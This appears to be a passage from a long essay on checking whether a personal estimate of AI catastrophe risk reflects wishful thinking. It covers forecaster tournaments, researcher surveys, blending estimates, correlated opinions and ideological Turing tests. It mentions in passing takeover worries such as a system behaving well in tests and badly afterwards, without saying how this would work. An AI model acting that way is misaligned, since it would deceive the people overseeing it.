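The test can also miss motivated reasoning. If Ruth's wish for safety had lowered her starting estimate but not affected how she read later evidence, she would reach the same number in either order. Little and Nunnari consider this form of bias nearly impossible to detect with any study design.

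### Friends, critics and bad days

People can hold a belief because of who they spend time with. Matuschak's notes on Julia Galef's 2021 book *The Scout Mindset* list looking good to others and fitting into a group among the purposes a defended belief can serve. Ruth can test for this with her earlier diary of mood and estimates if she also records who she was with. She should choose a few weeks in which she reads nothing new about AI. Suppose her average answers are as follows.

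| | Good days | Bad days |
|---|---|---|
| To worried friends | 14% | 19% |
| To sceptical colleagues | 6% | 8% |

Her mood changes the odds by a factor of about 1.4 and her audience by about 2.6, so a record of her mood alone would have missed the larger influence. Averaging the four entries as odds, by multiplying them and taking the fourth root, gives about 11%. That is a better summary than whichever number she gave last, provided her errors roughly cancel out, which they wouldn't if everyone she knew were calm.

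Some of the difference may be politeness. Ruth might say 6% to a colleague just to avoid an argument, so she should write down a private number before each conversation and another the next morning. If only the spoken number changes, she is being tactful, but if the private one drifts towards the view of whoever she saw last, the people she talks to are affecting her beliefs. She should also check that everyone means the same thing by "doom", because a worried friend may include a permanent loss of human control while a colleague thinks only of extinction.

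Ruth's estimate may also change with her audience because someone gives her a new argument. If a colleague tells her something she didn't know, she should change her estimate and keep the change when she is next among worried friends. If she drops the change as soon as she sees them, either she never believed what the colleague said or her friends countered it, and she should be able to say which.

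### What her plans imply

Ruth might also compare her number with what she does about savings, work and family. If she said 30% in January while paying into a pension as usual, perhaps she never really believed the 30%.

But most plans are sensible whether her estimate is 10% or 30%. Suppose that, if no catastrophe comes first, a pound saved is worth 25% more to her in retirement than a pound spent today. Saving is then worthwhile as long as the risk of catastrophe before she retires is below 20%. At 10%, a saved pound is worth £1.13 on average and she should save, while at 30% it is worth 88p and she should spend. If the retirement pound were worth 50% more, she should save in both cases. If her 30% covered the next fifty years but she retires in twenty, the risk that matters for this decision is lower than 30%.

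Other choices are even harder to interpret. Whether Ruth should retrain to work on AI safety depends on whether she would be good at it. Couples may have children despite a substantial risk, or decide against it for reasons unrelated to AI. People also keep habits they can't justify, or go along with what their families want. A mismatch between words and actions could mean that someone doesn't believe the number they gave, that their plan is a mistake, or that the plan never depended on the number.

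The dates may be more useful. If Ruth gave up the idea of retraining in March, because it was expensive and she liked her job, and her estimate fell in April, her need to justify that decision may have lowered the estimate. This is less likely if the estimate fell first, although she may already have been hoping for a reason to stay.

### Galef's thought experiments

*The Scout Mindset* also contains thought experiments in which people change one feature of a situation and see whether their judgment changes. Quillette's *Five Lessons from Julia Galef's The Scout Mindset* (2022) recounts an example of one, the double standard test. In 2009, a Democrat considering his party's plan to abolish the filibuster imagined George W. Bush using a similar tactic for a war budget and realised he wouldn't have liked it. Ruth could imagine that the head of an AI company had lowered their estimate from 30%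 to 10% in three months and given exactly her reasons. If she would have suspected the executive of wishful thinking, she should explain why her own case is different.

Internet Infidels' *Review of The Scout Mindset* describes four more tests. For the outsider test, Ruth imagines coming to the subject without her own history, including the frightening winter. For the conformity test, she supposes that the friends who share her 10% no longer do. Their opinions are weak evidence, so her estimate could reasonably change a little, but it shouldn't change much. For the selective sceptic test, as in the last step of her news ledger, she considers whether a rebuttal's method would have convinced her if it had supported the other side. For the status quo test, she imagines that her current estimate is 20% and considers whether her evidence would persuade her to move to 10%.

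These exercises depend on people predicting their own reactions, and Lilley and Wheaton's experiment suggests they may do this badly. General advice has a poor record too, judging by Taber and Lodge's instructions to be objective and Pronin's explanation of the bias. Galef's tests may work better than either because they give people a particular comparison to make. But Galef told MBS.works (2021) that even people who accept that they are biased find it very hard to notice themselves rationalising at the time.

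Where possible, Ruth should actually carry out the comparison. Sam could rewrite her reasons as if a stranger had given them, mix them with several other people's reasons for raising or lowering an estimate, and have her grade them all some months later. If she recognises her own, he can ask someone else to grade the set.

### When a comforting number is stable

A sound estimate should change little under these tests, but an unsound one can pass too. Suppose 80% of people who reasoned fairly would give consistent answers, as would 60% of those who reasoned wishfully. If Ruth initially thinks there is a 50% chance that she reasoned fairly, passing raises it only to 57%, while failing lowers it to 33%.

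A comforting belief may become more consistent with time. After a year of telling people 10%, Ruth will know the number by heart and repeat it whatever the format, the audience or her mood. Sam can instead ask for the probabilities behind her estimate and multiply them himself, much as Carlsmith did when he compared his 5% with his 65% chance that building such AI would become feasible by 2070. If Ruth now gives an 80% chance that someone builds AI capable of a catastrophe and a 30% chance that it then causes one, her answers imply 24%, and she no longer has reasons for the 10% she has been reciting. Even if her answers do multiply to 10%, her wish for safety could have lowered each of them.

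## How far should forecasters and expert surveys pull a personal estimate?

Comparing the numbers behind Ruth's 10% with one another won't reveal whether her wish for safety lowered them all. Comparing them with other people's estimates might, because her wishes don't affect those. But the best-known outside estimates of AI risk range from below half a percent to about 10%, and someone who chooses among them after seeing them can justify almost any revision.

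### The main anchors

The lowest of these figures comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and then tried to persuade one another. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

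AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI venues. In 2023 it asked 1,321 of them how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. AI Impacts ran another survey in December 2024, so anyone who uses the 5% should date it to 2023.

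The most recent anchor is the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which answered questions about catastrophe between 19 May and 10 June 2026.

| Anchor | Year | Question | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | The same | 3% |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline | 5% |
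| Expert panel | 2026 | AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

These people answered different questions. Only the AI Impacts question covers a permanent AI takeover that leaves billions of people alive. If an AI disaster killed a fifth of humanity and the survivors recovered, only the panel's question would cover it. Ruth's doom estimate includes permanent disasters short of extinction, so the AI Impacts question is the closest to hers. The panel's answers also depend on how fast AI progresses by 2030. If she gives the rapid scenario a 50% chance and treats everything else as slow, the panel's combined estimate is 6%.

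Different definitions can't explain the whole spread, because the tournament's superforecasters and AI experts answered the same question and their odds still differed by a factor of eight.

Aggregates on Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, change as people revise their forecasts, so Ruth would have to note the date and the exact question along with the number. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that such sites cover only a small selection of general-interest questions and that their rules for settling them are a constant nuisance. Forecasters also score best by answering zero on questions about extinction, because nobody would be left to reward a correct warning.

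### Who answered, and who didn't

In 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers and 15% replied. If the other 85% are much less worried, the true median could be far below 5%.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* makes a good case that the result was not caused by worried people being more likely to reply. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. The best evidence is that respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Some groups replied less often than others, but this didn't always inflate the risk estimate. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates, for example, were less likely to reply and gave higher estimates when they did.

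Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also reports critics' complaint that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea. AI Impacts partly tested for this by asking several versions of the question, and the medians were all 5% or 10%. Wording had a much larger effect on the dates the surveyed researchers gave for automation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that their median dates differed by more than 69 years depending on whether the question was about machines that could do most human jobs or about the full automation of labour.

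The steady 5% still doesn't show that the respondents had thought carefully. Someone who writes 5% but can't remember considering the subject may only mean "unlikely", as members of the public seemed to in the experiment with "1 in X" answers. AI Impacts itself says to treat the answers as rough estimates.

A survey by a University College London team seems to point the other way. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the team asked over 4,000 AI researchers and found little concern about existential risk. AI Impacts, which runs a competing survey, puts the response rate at 4%. AI Impacts isn't a neutral judge, but a lower response rate leaves more room for unrepresentative answers.

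Selection matters most when people join a group because they are interested in the subject. The Harvard audience that gave a median of around 50% had come to hear about AI risk. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Many of them have probably studied the arguments more closely than the average AI researcher, but many also chose their careers because they found those arguments convincing.

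### How well these people have predicted AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored forecasts on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, the first to be settled. Four of these were about AI benchmarks, and progress beat expectations on all four. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, to which superforecasters had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

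If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts over the superforecasters as judges of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four reflect the same fast trend, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio between 2 and 4.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons. Individual members of both groups failed to beat a rule that assumed nothing would change. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, so Ruth has good reason to prefer a group's median to one famous person's opinion.

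In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored a wider range of forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. Experts had underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were also too low. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most people expected, but models reached 94% by September. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher thought AI wouldn't solve a problem on the level of the Millennium problems until about 2054. OpenAI published its solution to one of them, Navier–Stokes, 21 months after the survey.

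Other reviews are more favorable to the forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in one survey were mostly close. Forecasters expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%, but they underestimated the score on a test of hacking skills by 20 percentage points. People have also overestimated progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario of very fast progress and found that the measurable parts were happening at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%.

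### Does being wrong about progress mean being wrong about catastrophe?

Ruth would be going too far if she ignored the superforecasters' 0.38% because they misjudged AI so badly. Suppose a superforecaster arrived at 0.38% by giving a 20% chance to AI powerful enough to cause extinction, and a 1.9% chance that it then does. Becoming certain that such AI was coming would raise their estimate only to 1.9%. For a change in their view of capabilities alone to raise it to 5%, they would have to have started out thinking such AI at most 7.6% likely.

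The expert panel's answers imply an adjustment of the same size. The median expert's estimate for a catastrophe by 2100 was five times higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. Fast progress therefore matters most for people who were calm because they expected slow progress, such as the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration.

The tournament offers a more direct check, though a weak one. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. But the settled questions covered much besides AI, and nobody knows whether skill at predicting three years ahead carries over to predicting eighty years ahead.

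Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. So they underestimated what AI could do, but not its economic effects so far. Extinction would also be an effect on the world, which is some reason to trust their judgment of it more than their judgment of test scores. But large effects may come later. Overall, the record seems to justify an estimate a few times higher than the superforecasters', but it doesn't justify Ruth replacing their figure with one she likes better.

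### Combining two estimates

Once Ruth has an anchor, she needs a way to combine it with her own estimate. A common method is to average the log odds, which are the logarithms of the odds. If w is the weight she gives the anchor, then:

log odds of the blend = (1 − w) × her log odds + w × the anchor's log odds

With equal weights, this is the same as multiplying the two odds and taking the square root. Suppose she had done this in January, when her estimate was 30%, or odds of 0.429. The AI Impacts median of 5% is odds of 0.0526, so the blended odds are √(0.429 × 0.0526) = 0.150, a probability of 13%. The superforecasters' 0.38% is odds of 0.0038, which gives blended odds of 0.040, a probability of 4%.

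Ordinary averages would be 17.5% and 15.2%, which are close even though one anchor is thirteen times the other. Averaging log odds gives more weight to the difference between 1 in 20 and 1 in 260. That is appropriate if people mean their small numbers precisely, but it magnifies the error if they don't. It also gives extreme answers a lot of influence. Seven of the tournament's participants gave AI extinction a probability of exactly zero, and blending Ruth's estimate with one of theirs this way would give zero, whatever her own estimate was. Using a group's median avoids this.

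### Shopping for an anchor

Ruth could choose from many estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists those of well-known people, from LeCun's less than 0.01% to computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9%. The table shows what her 30% would become if she gave each anchor the same weight as her own view.

| Anchor | Its estimate | Ruth's 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Below 0.01% | Below 0.7% |
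| Superforecasters in the tournament | 0.38% | 4% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 3% | 10% |
| AI Impacts, median | 5% | 13% |
| AI Impacts, mean | 16.2% | 22% |
| Attendees of the 2026 summit | 25% | 27% |
| Harvard audience | About 50% | 40% |
| Yampolskiy | 99.9% | 95% |

She could raise her result from 13% to 22% by using the same survey's mean instead of its median. She could also adjust the weight to end at 10%, by giving 64% to the AI Impacts median or 29% to the superforecasters. Someone who wants to be alarmed can do the same. A person at 10% who gives equal weight to their own estimate and that of Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher who is above 80%, will end up at 40% or more.

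The third row could account for Ruth's whole drop. If she still finds the arguments for catastrophe as strong as she did in January, but now defers halfway to the tournament's AI experts, she should be at 10%. That would be a respectable reason to lower her estimate, and she wouldn't need to rebut the arguments. But the experts' estimate had been public since 2023. If she knew about it in January and gave it no weight, she has to explain why it deserved half the weight in April.

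One safeguard is to choose the anchor and its weight before seeing the figure. This is hard with famous numbers, but Ruth can commit to a weight for the next survey in a series. Suppose her estimate is 30% and she has decided to give the next AI Impacts median a weight of 20%. A result of 5% would move her to 22%, and a result of 20% would move her to 28%. She should also write down beforehand that she will use the median, and for which version of the question.

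Using several anchors makes her estimate less sensitive to which ones she chooses. If she gives half the weight to her own 30% and divides the rest equally among the AI Impacts median and the tournament's two groups, she gets 8%. Leaving out any one of those three anchors would give her between 6% and 12%, while using only one would give her between 4% and 13%. The result still depends on how much weight she gives her own estimate, so she should fix that in advance too.

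### Opinions that come from one another

Averaging isn't always the right way to combine opinions. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of an illness, and two doctors each see a test result that triples the odds. Each doctor now estimates 25%. If the results came from independent tests, the odds should go up ninefold, to a probability of 50%, which is higher than either doctor's estimate. If both doctors saw the same result, the answer is 25%, because the second opinion adds no new evidence.

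Opinions about AI risk are mostly closer to the second case. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that leading AI researchers publicly backed the warning in September 2026. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. These people could have stayed silent, so their support is some evidence. But they know each other's arguments and follow the same developments, so Ruth would badly overcount the evidence if she treated each endorsement as an independent discovery of the danger.

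A standard formula gives a sense of the size of this problem. If n equally reliable people make errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is worth as much as this number of independent opinions:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors in people's opinions have a correlation of 0.5, ten opinions are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to about 2. If the errors of the 1,321 researchers in the AI Impacts survey had a correlation of 0.3, their answers would be equivalent to about three independent opinions. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but a large sample doesn't protect against a mistake that most of the field shares.

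The tournament's forecasts weren't independent either, since persuasion was part of the design. One participant, who had given AI extinction a 22% chance, later suspected that others had anchored on two estimates of around 10% in the question materials and hadn't wanted to look more extreme.

Ruth could also ask an AI system for a forecast. Alexander reports that the best AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how quickly this success fades on less traditional ones. Questions about extinction are among the least traditional. The system has probably also learned from the published estimates Ruth has been reading, so its answer would partly repeat them. She could also easily keep rewording the question until she got a number she liked.

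Her own estimate may also be partly copied. If one of the rebuttals that calmed her relied on superforecasters seeing little risk, her 10% already includes their opinion, and blending it with their 0.38% would count that opinion twice. She should therefore keep one estimate based on the arguments alone and another that also takes other people's views into account. She can use the second to make decisions, but she should give the first to anyone who plans to average it with other people's estimates.

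When someone shares a blended estimate without saying that it is blended, others may count the same opinion twice. Suppose Ruth's own view is 30% and a colleague's is 3%. Ruth blends the two equally and tells the colleague 10%. The colleague mistakes this for Ruth's own view, blends it equally with 3%, and gets 5.6%. The colleague's opinion has now received three-quarters of the weight, although both of them meant to weigh the two views equally.

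### Deferring to others or trusting the arguments

Philosophers disagree about how much weight Ruth should give other people's opinions. Conciliationists think that when someone as well informed and careful as you reaches a different answer, you should move towards theirs. David Christensen gives the example of two friends, equally good at arithmetic, who work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Each should now be much less confident. It would be strange for either to insist that the other made the mistake when their disagreement is the only sign of one.

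Adam Elga adds an argument for doing this. Suppose Ruth favours her own answer whenever she and an equally good judge disagree. After a hundred disagreements, she could look back, count herself right in most of them, and conclude from her own verdicts alone that she was the better judge all along.

Thomas Kelly, by contrast, argues that the original evidence still matters after the disagreement. Suppose the arguments support 30% and Ruth has assessed them correctly, while an equally clever friend has misread them and says 5%. If each gives the two estimates equal weight, both move to 13%. Ruth has to abandon the right answer because someone else made an error, and the arguments themselves no longer affect her estimate. Deferring can also mislead a whole field. Anyone who adopted the median researcher's view in December 2024 would have expected to wait three decades for a result like the one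 OpenAI published in 2026.

The two sides could agree about the restaurant and still disagree about AI, because it is much harder to say who is an equally good judge of AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that only 21% of the AI experts it surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid shutdown. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. If Ruth has spent months on these arguments, she may reasonably doubt that an expert who has never encountered them can judge the risk better than she can. But familiarity doesn't seem to explain everything, because in the AI Impacts survey, the researchers who had thought least about the subject gave the same median as the rest.

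Elga himself thought messy disagreements differ from disagreements about arithmetic. People who disagree about catastrophe usually also disagree about how fast AI will advance, how governments will react and which researchers are sensible, so each side already has reasons to rate the other's judgment lower. This may help explain why the two groups in the adversarial collaboration barely changed their estimates after eight weeks of argument.

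Ruth has a reason to lean towards the conciliationists that is missing from Kelly's example. There she has assessed the arguments correctly, but in life she suspects that relief may have distorted her assessment. The superforecasters may be biased too, but not by her relief. Her wish for reassurance can also affect whom she trusts, because a comforting answer can make a group look wiser. She should therefore judge each group by its track record and the time it has spent on the question, without considering its answer. If she thought in January that superforecasters deserved a weight of 20%, their estimate of 0.38% should lower hers from 30% to 14%. To get to 4%, she would have to raise their weight to 50%, for a reason she would also have accepted if their estimate had been 60%.

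## Can you still argue convincingly for the estimate you gave up?

In January, when Ruth's estimate was 30%, she would have disagreed with the 10% she holds now. If she lowered it because she found answers to the arguments for 30%, she should still be able to state those arguments so that people at 30% recognise them as their own. If the best she can manage is "AI will wake up and hate us", she may have answered an argument that few of them believed.

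### Caplan's proposal

The economist Bryan Caplan suggested a way to check this in a post for Econlib (2011). Paul Krugman had said in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think, but conservatives can't do the same for liberals. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to bet against him. Caplan would join a chat room with five randomly chosen liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour, then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians. Caplan called this the ideological Turing test, after Alan Turing's test of whether a judge can tell a machine from a human.

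The judges have to hold the view being imitated, and they mustn't know who the impostor is. Ilya Somin, a libertarian legal scholar, tried the test informally by posting liberal arguments, and more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. In *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011), he blamed this partly on readers already knowing his politics and being on their guard.

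Caplan also argued that if people can explain a position correctly and still reject it, the position is less likely to be true. Ruth shouldn't use this to lower her estimate again after passing. She rejects the 30% because of the rebuttals, which she has already counted.

### What happened when people tried it

The blogger Leah Libresco ran several trials on religion. In the first year, when Libresco was still an atheist, 93 Christian readers judged 15 statements of Christian belief, some of them written by atheists. According to Patheos' *Christian Round Winners* (2012), Libresco's own imitation convinced 78% of these readers, more than any real Christian's statement did, and one real Christian convinced only 30%. On average, the eight real Christians convinced 59% and the six atheists 49%, leaving out an entrant who claimed to be both. Outsiders are evidently poor judges of an imitation,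 since among another 85 readers, all atheists, who judged the same statements, the atheists convinced slightly more than the real Christians did, 55% to 53%.

Later rounds were just as mixed. The three most convincing entries in Patheos' *Christian Round Winners* (2013) all came from sincere Christians, but two atheists convinced a majority, and two other sincere Christians convinced only 35% and 21%. In Patheos' *Atheist Round Winners* (2013), two Christian bloggers ranked above all five real atheists.

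Judges sometimes relied on poor clues. Libresco recalls in *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument* that one Catholic passed as an atheist because many judges assumed no Christian would enjoy a particular webcomic. A commenter added that sincere entrants may do best by writing what a typical member of their group would say, in which case an impostor only has to imitate the stereotype.

Controlled studies disagree about how well people do. Another Econlib post describes a 1972 experiment by Dawes, Singer and Lemons, in which students who supported or opposed the Vietnam War wrote statements for a typical "hawk" and a typical "dove". Each group rejected more of the statements its opponents had written for it than of those its own members had written. Mike Yeomans's *The straw man effect* (2022) reports similar difficulty among Americans asked for the most common arguments for and against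 Obamacare. Knowing more about politics improved only their account of their own side. Their imitations also tended to be less extreme than the real arguments. Someone who has become less worried about AI could easily make the same mistake and write a case for their old estimate of 30% that is too mild to alarm anyone.

People did better in Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*. 902 partisans each wrote at least 100 words on why they were Democrats or Republicans, and about half were pretending. Another 746 partisans couldn't tell the real statements from the fakes, even for their own party. The writers couldn't predict which statements would succeed, so Ruth shouldn't rely on her own sense of whether she would pass. A statistical model got about 70% right, so the fakes did differ from the real statements in ways that readers missed.

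Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, asked 600 people for reasons on both sides of Brexit, veganism or Covid vaccines. Another 1,200 people rated how much they agreed with each reason. Depending on the topic, between 54% and 71% of the reasons people wrote for the side they opposed passed, meaning that side agreed with them at least as much as it agreed with its own members' reasons on average. This test was easier than Caplan's, because nobody had to spot an impostor and the researchers had removed insults that would have revealed some writers' real views. People who often read about the topic, or discussed it with opponents, were no more likely to pass, so Ruth's months of reading don't guarantee that she would.

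Nobody appears to have published a judged ideological Turing test on AI risk. LessWrong's list of posts, *Ideological Turing Tests*, includes a trial about vegetarianism but none about doom estimates. The closest match is the 2023 adversarial collaboration, in which each side could summarise the other's arguments well but nobody had to pass as an opponent.

### Improving the argument is a different exercise

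Ruth might write the best case for 30% that she can think of, which is called steelmanning. Rob Bensinger's *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* defines it as addressing the best form of someone's argument, even if they didn't present that form. The resulting argument may be one that people who hold the view have never thought of or wouldn't accept.

Suppose people whose estimate is 30% fear that companies will build powerful systems whose goals nobody can check. Ruth, trying to be generous, restates this as a worry that companies will release faulty products too quickly. She finds the new version more sensible, but it is a different claim, and she can agree with it without raising her estimate. A comment on *ITT-passing and civility are good* describes this habit, in which people replace a claim they find obviously false with a similar but more plausible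 one. The philosophy paper *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) calls inappropriate improvements of this kind "iron man" fallacies.

Zack Davis defends steelmanning in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*. Davis is usually more interested in the world than in other people's models of it, and would rather repair a faulty criticism and learn from it than rebut it as it stands. This is the right approach for deciding how high Ruth's estimate should be. If she can build a better case for 30% than its believers have, she needs to answer that case too. But she could build it without ever having understood the case she abandoned, so she should write the improved case and the original separately. Davis also concedes that people sometimes make an argument worse while believing they have improved it, and recommends the ideological Turing test as the remedy.

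### Remembering what one used to think

Ruth has an advantage over Caplan and Krugman because she once held the view she is imitating. One of Caplan's readers, a socialist turned libertarian, expected no trouble stating the socialist arguments but doubted being able to "sell" them without believing them.

Former believers may find even stating their old views harder than they expect. In Bem and McConnell's experiment, people whose views had shifted said they had thought the same thing all along. Nisbett and Wilson also describe a study by Goethals and Reckman, in which high-school students discussed busing to integrate schools. One member of each group was secretly working for the researchers and argued persuasively against the others' position. The students' opinions shifted. They then remembered their original questionnaire answers as closer to their new views than they had been, even though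 they knew the researchers still had the questionnaires.

Ruth may remember that her estimate was 30% but forget why. In *Fooling the Victim*, Stevens (2021) argues that people who have forgotten parts of their original reasoning can be taken in by a straw man of their own view. This is a philosophical argument, not a memory experiment, but if it is right, Ruth could write a weak case for 30% and sincerely think it was what she used to believe. It is therefore best to compare her case with something she wrote in January. If she didn't write a statement then, she can use messages to friends or diary notes.

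### A version for Ruth

1. Without rereading anything from January, Ruth answers the question "Why do you put the risk at about 30%?" in 300 words.
2. Sam collects answers of the same length from people who still say about 30% and have read roughly as much as she has. He corrects everyone's spelling and removes personal details.
3. Sam finds judges who also say about 30% and don't know Ruth. Each reads one believer's answer and Ruth's, in random order, and picks the impostor.
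4. Sam repeats this with new judges, using Ruth's January statement in place of her new one.
5. If Ruth passes, other judges put written questions to her and to a believer, since a short statement is easier to fake than a conversation.

A judge who guesses has a 50% chance of being right. The probability that at least eight of ten guessing judges pick Ruth is:

(45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 5.5%

The three numbers in the bracket are the ways of getting exactly eight, nine and ten right. So even if eight judges identify her, luck remains a reasonable explanation. The result is still evidence that judges can recognise her, because exactly eight correct answers are about 5.3 times as likely if they can do so 70% of the time as if they are guessing.

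A good result is also hard to interpret. Judges who can recognise her 70% of the time will get eight or more right out of ten in only 38% of such tests, so she would usually go undetected. Forty judges would make the test more reliable, because guessers would get 26 or more right only 4% of the time, while judges with 70% accuracy would do so about 80% of the time.

These figures assume that the judges' errors are independent. If all forty read the same statement, one odd phrase could give her away to most of them, or a lucky reference could fool them, as the webcomic did. Ruth could instead write four statements on different aspects of the risk and have ten judges read each.

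### Reading the result

Suppose Sam finds enough judges to get clear answers. The January statement helps to explain a failure.

| January statement | New statement | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | Ruth still understands the view she gave up |
| Passes | Fails | She has forgotten the case for 30% or now caricatures it |
| Fails | Fails | She borrowed the 30% without understanding the case, or held it for unusual reasons |
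| Fails | Passes | She has learned more about the view since leaving it |

If both statements fail, Ruth may have picked up the 30% from friends or a podcast. Her rebuttals could still be good, but she can't say they answered the arguments that had convinced her, because there were none. She should work out a fresh estimate instead of adjusting the old one.

But sincere people can also fail to convince readers. Alas, Blog's *Intellectual Turing Test Results* reports that its writer, who supported social justice activism, convinced 75% of readers while posing as an opponent. Among the entries by sincere supporters, the writer's honest entry tied for the one readers thought most likely to be fake, perhaps because it was short and hurried.

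If only the new statement fails, Sam should list the reasons given in each statement. Perhaps Ruth's main worry in January was that a system could behave well during tests and badly afterwards, and her new statement leaves this out. She should then check whether any of the rebuttals answered it. She can make this comparison without judges, and she may learn more from it than from their votes.

Passing shows that Ruth understands the case for 30%, but she may still have rejected it because she wanted to feel better. People can argue convincingly for views they don't hold. Experimental History gives the example of Ron Stallworth, a Black police officer who posed as a white supremacist by phone in 1978 and was so convincing that the local Ku Klux Klan tried to put him in charge. Brand and colleagues also warn that a test of mimicry can't reveal what the mimic believes. In their study, people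 who passed the test on Brexit had only slightly more generous views of their opponents. Of those who passed, 41% rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed.

Suppose 90% of people who revised honestly would pass this test, and 80% of those who revised wishfully would too. If Ruth thinks there is a 50% chance that she revised wishfully, passing lowers that chance only to 47%, while failing raises it to 67%.

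### Side effects

Arguing for a view can shift people towards it, as it did for the participants who argued for ballot proposals in Little and Nunnari's experiment. Libresco's conversion to Catholicism in 2012, after she had successfully posed as a Christian in the test, isn't good evidence of this effect. Christianity Today's *Atheist Blogger Switches to Patheos Catholic Portal* attributes her conversion to her thinking about the foundations of morality.

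Ruth should record her estimate before she writes, the next day, and two weeks later. If it rises because she has rediscovered an argument she never answered, she should keep the increase until she can answer it. If it rises and then falls, and she can't name a reason for either change, the writing itself probably caused the rise.

Rehearsing the frightening case may also bring back the fear. Ruth can limit this by setting a time to stop and by sticking to arguments rather than picturing a takeover in detail. Vivid images could raise her estimate for reasons unrelated to evidence. Someone who was having panic attacks in January might reasonably postpone or skip the test, and others shouldn't treat that as a sign of motivated reasoning.

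### When the estimate has gone up

People who have become more worried can take the same test with sceptics as judges. The forum author who moved from 2.76% to 17.42% is well placed to try it, because the 2025 post records the reasons for the lower figure. The author could write a new defence of 2.76% from memory and see whether people who still hold estimates that low can tell it from a sincere one.

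Converts to alarm may fail the test by portraying sceptics as complacent or by sounding too well informed. Another comment on *ITT-passing and civility are good* suggests that people who find the first arguments about AI risk unconvincing tend not to read many more. A typical sceptic's case may therefore be short and general, and a convert who answers six technical arguments will stand out. Converts should decide beforehand which sceptics to imitate. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration had spent weeks on the question, so a convert who could pass as one of them would understand a much stronger case for low risk than a casual sceptic could give.

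## Does optimism deserve more suspicion than pessimism?

Ruth's worried friends might accept all of these tests and still think her 10% needs stricter checking than their 30%. They could point out that almost everyone would prefer to be safe, so a reassuring conclusion is more tempting than a frightening one. AI companies also profit when customers and governments feel reassured. And underestimating the risk of a catastrophe may do far more harm than overestimating it.

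Some experiments support the first point. Engelmann and colleagues found that people under threat leaned towards seeing the harmless pattern. Herd's essay on compounding biases describes a 2002 study by Dawson and colleagues in which people chose which cards to turn over to test a rule. About 15% correctly looked for a card that could break the rule. The figure was about 50% when breaking the rule would also have undermined evidence that they might die early. People tested the rule better when its conclusion was unwelcome, but someone who tests only unwelcome conclusions this well will end up too optimistic.

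However, a wish that almost everyone shares can't explain why Ruth says 10% and her friends say 30%. If it lowers everyone's estimate, it lowered their 30% as well, and both numbers need correcting. To suspect Ruth in particular, her friends need to identify a motive that only she has, or some sign that the wish affected her more. The wish may also be weaker than it seems. Participants in Thaler's experiments on good news showed no general lean towards the happier answer, and in the larger of Kube's samples on climate change, fewer than half the participants responded more to good news than to bad.

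### Explaining an error before finding one

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Benzene does have a ring structure, even though a dream is a poor source of chemistry.

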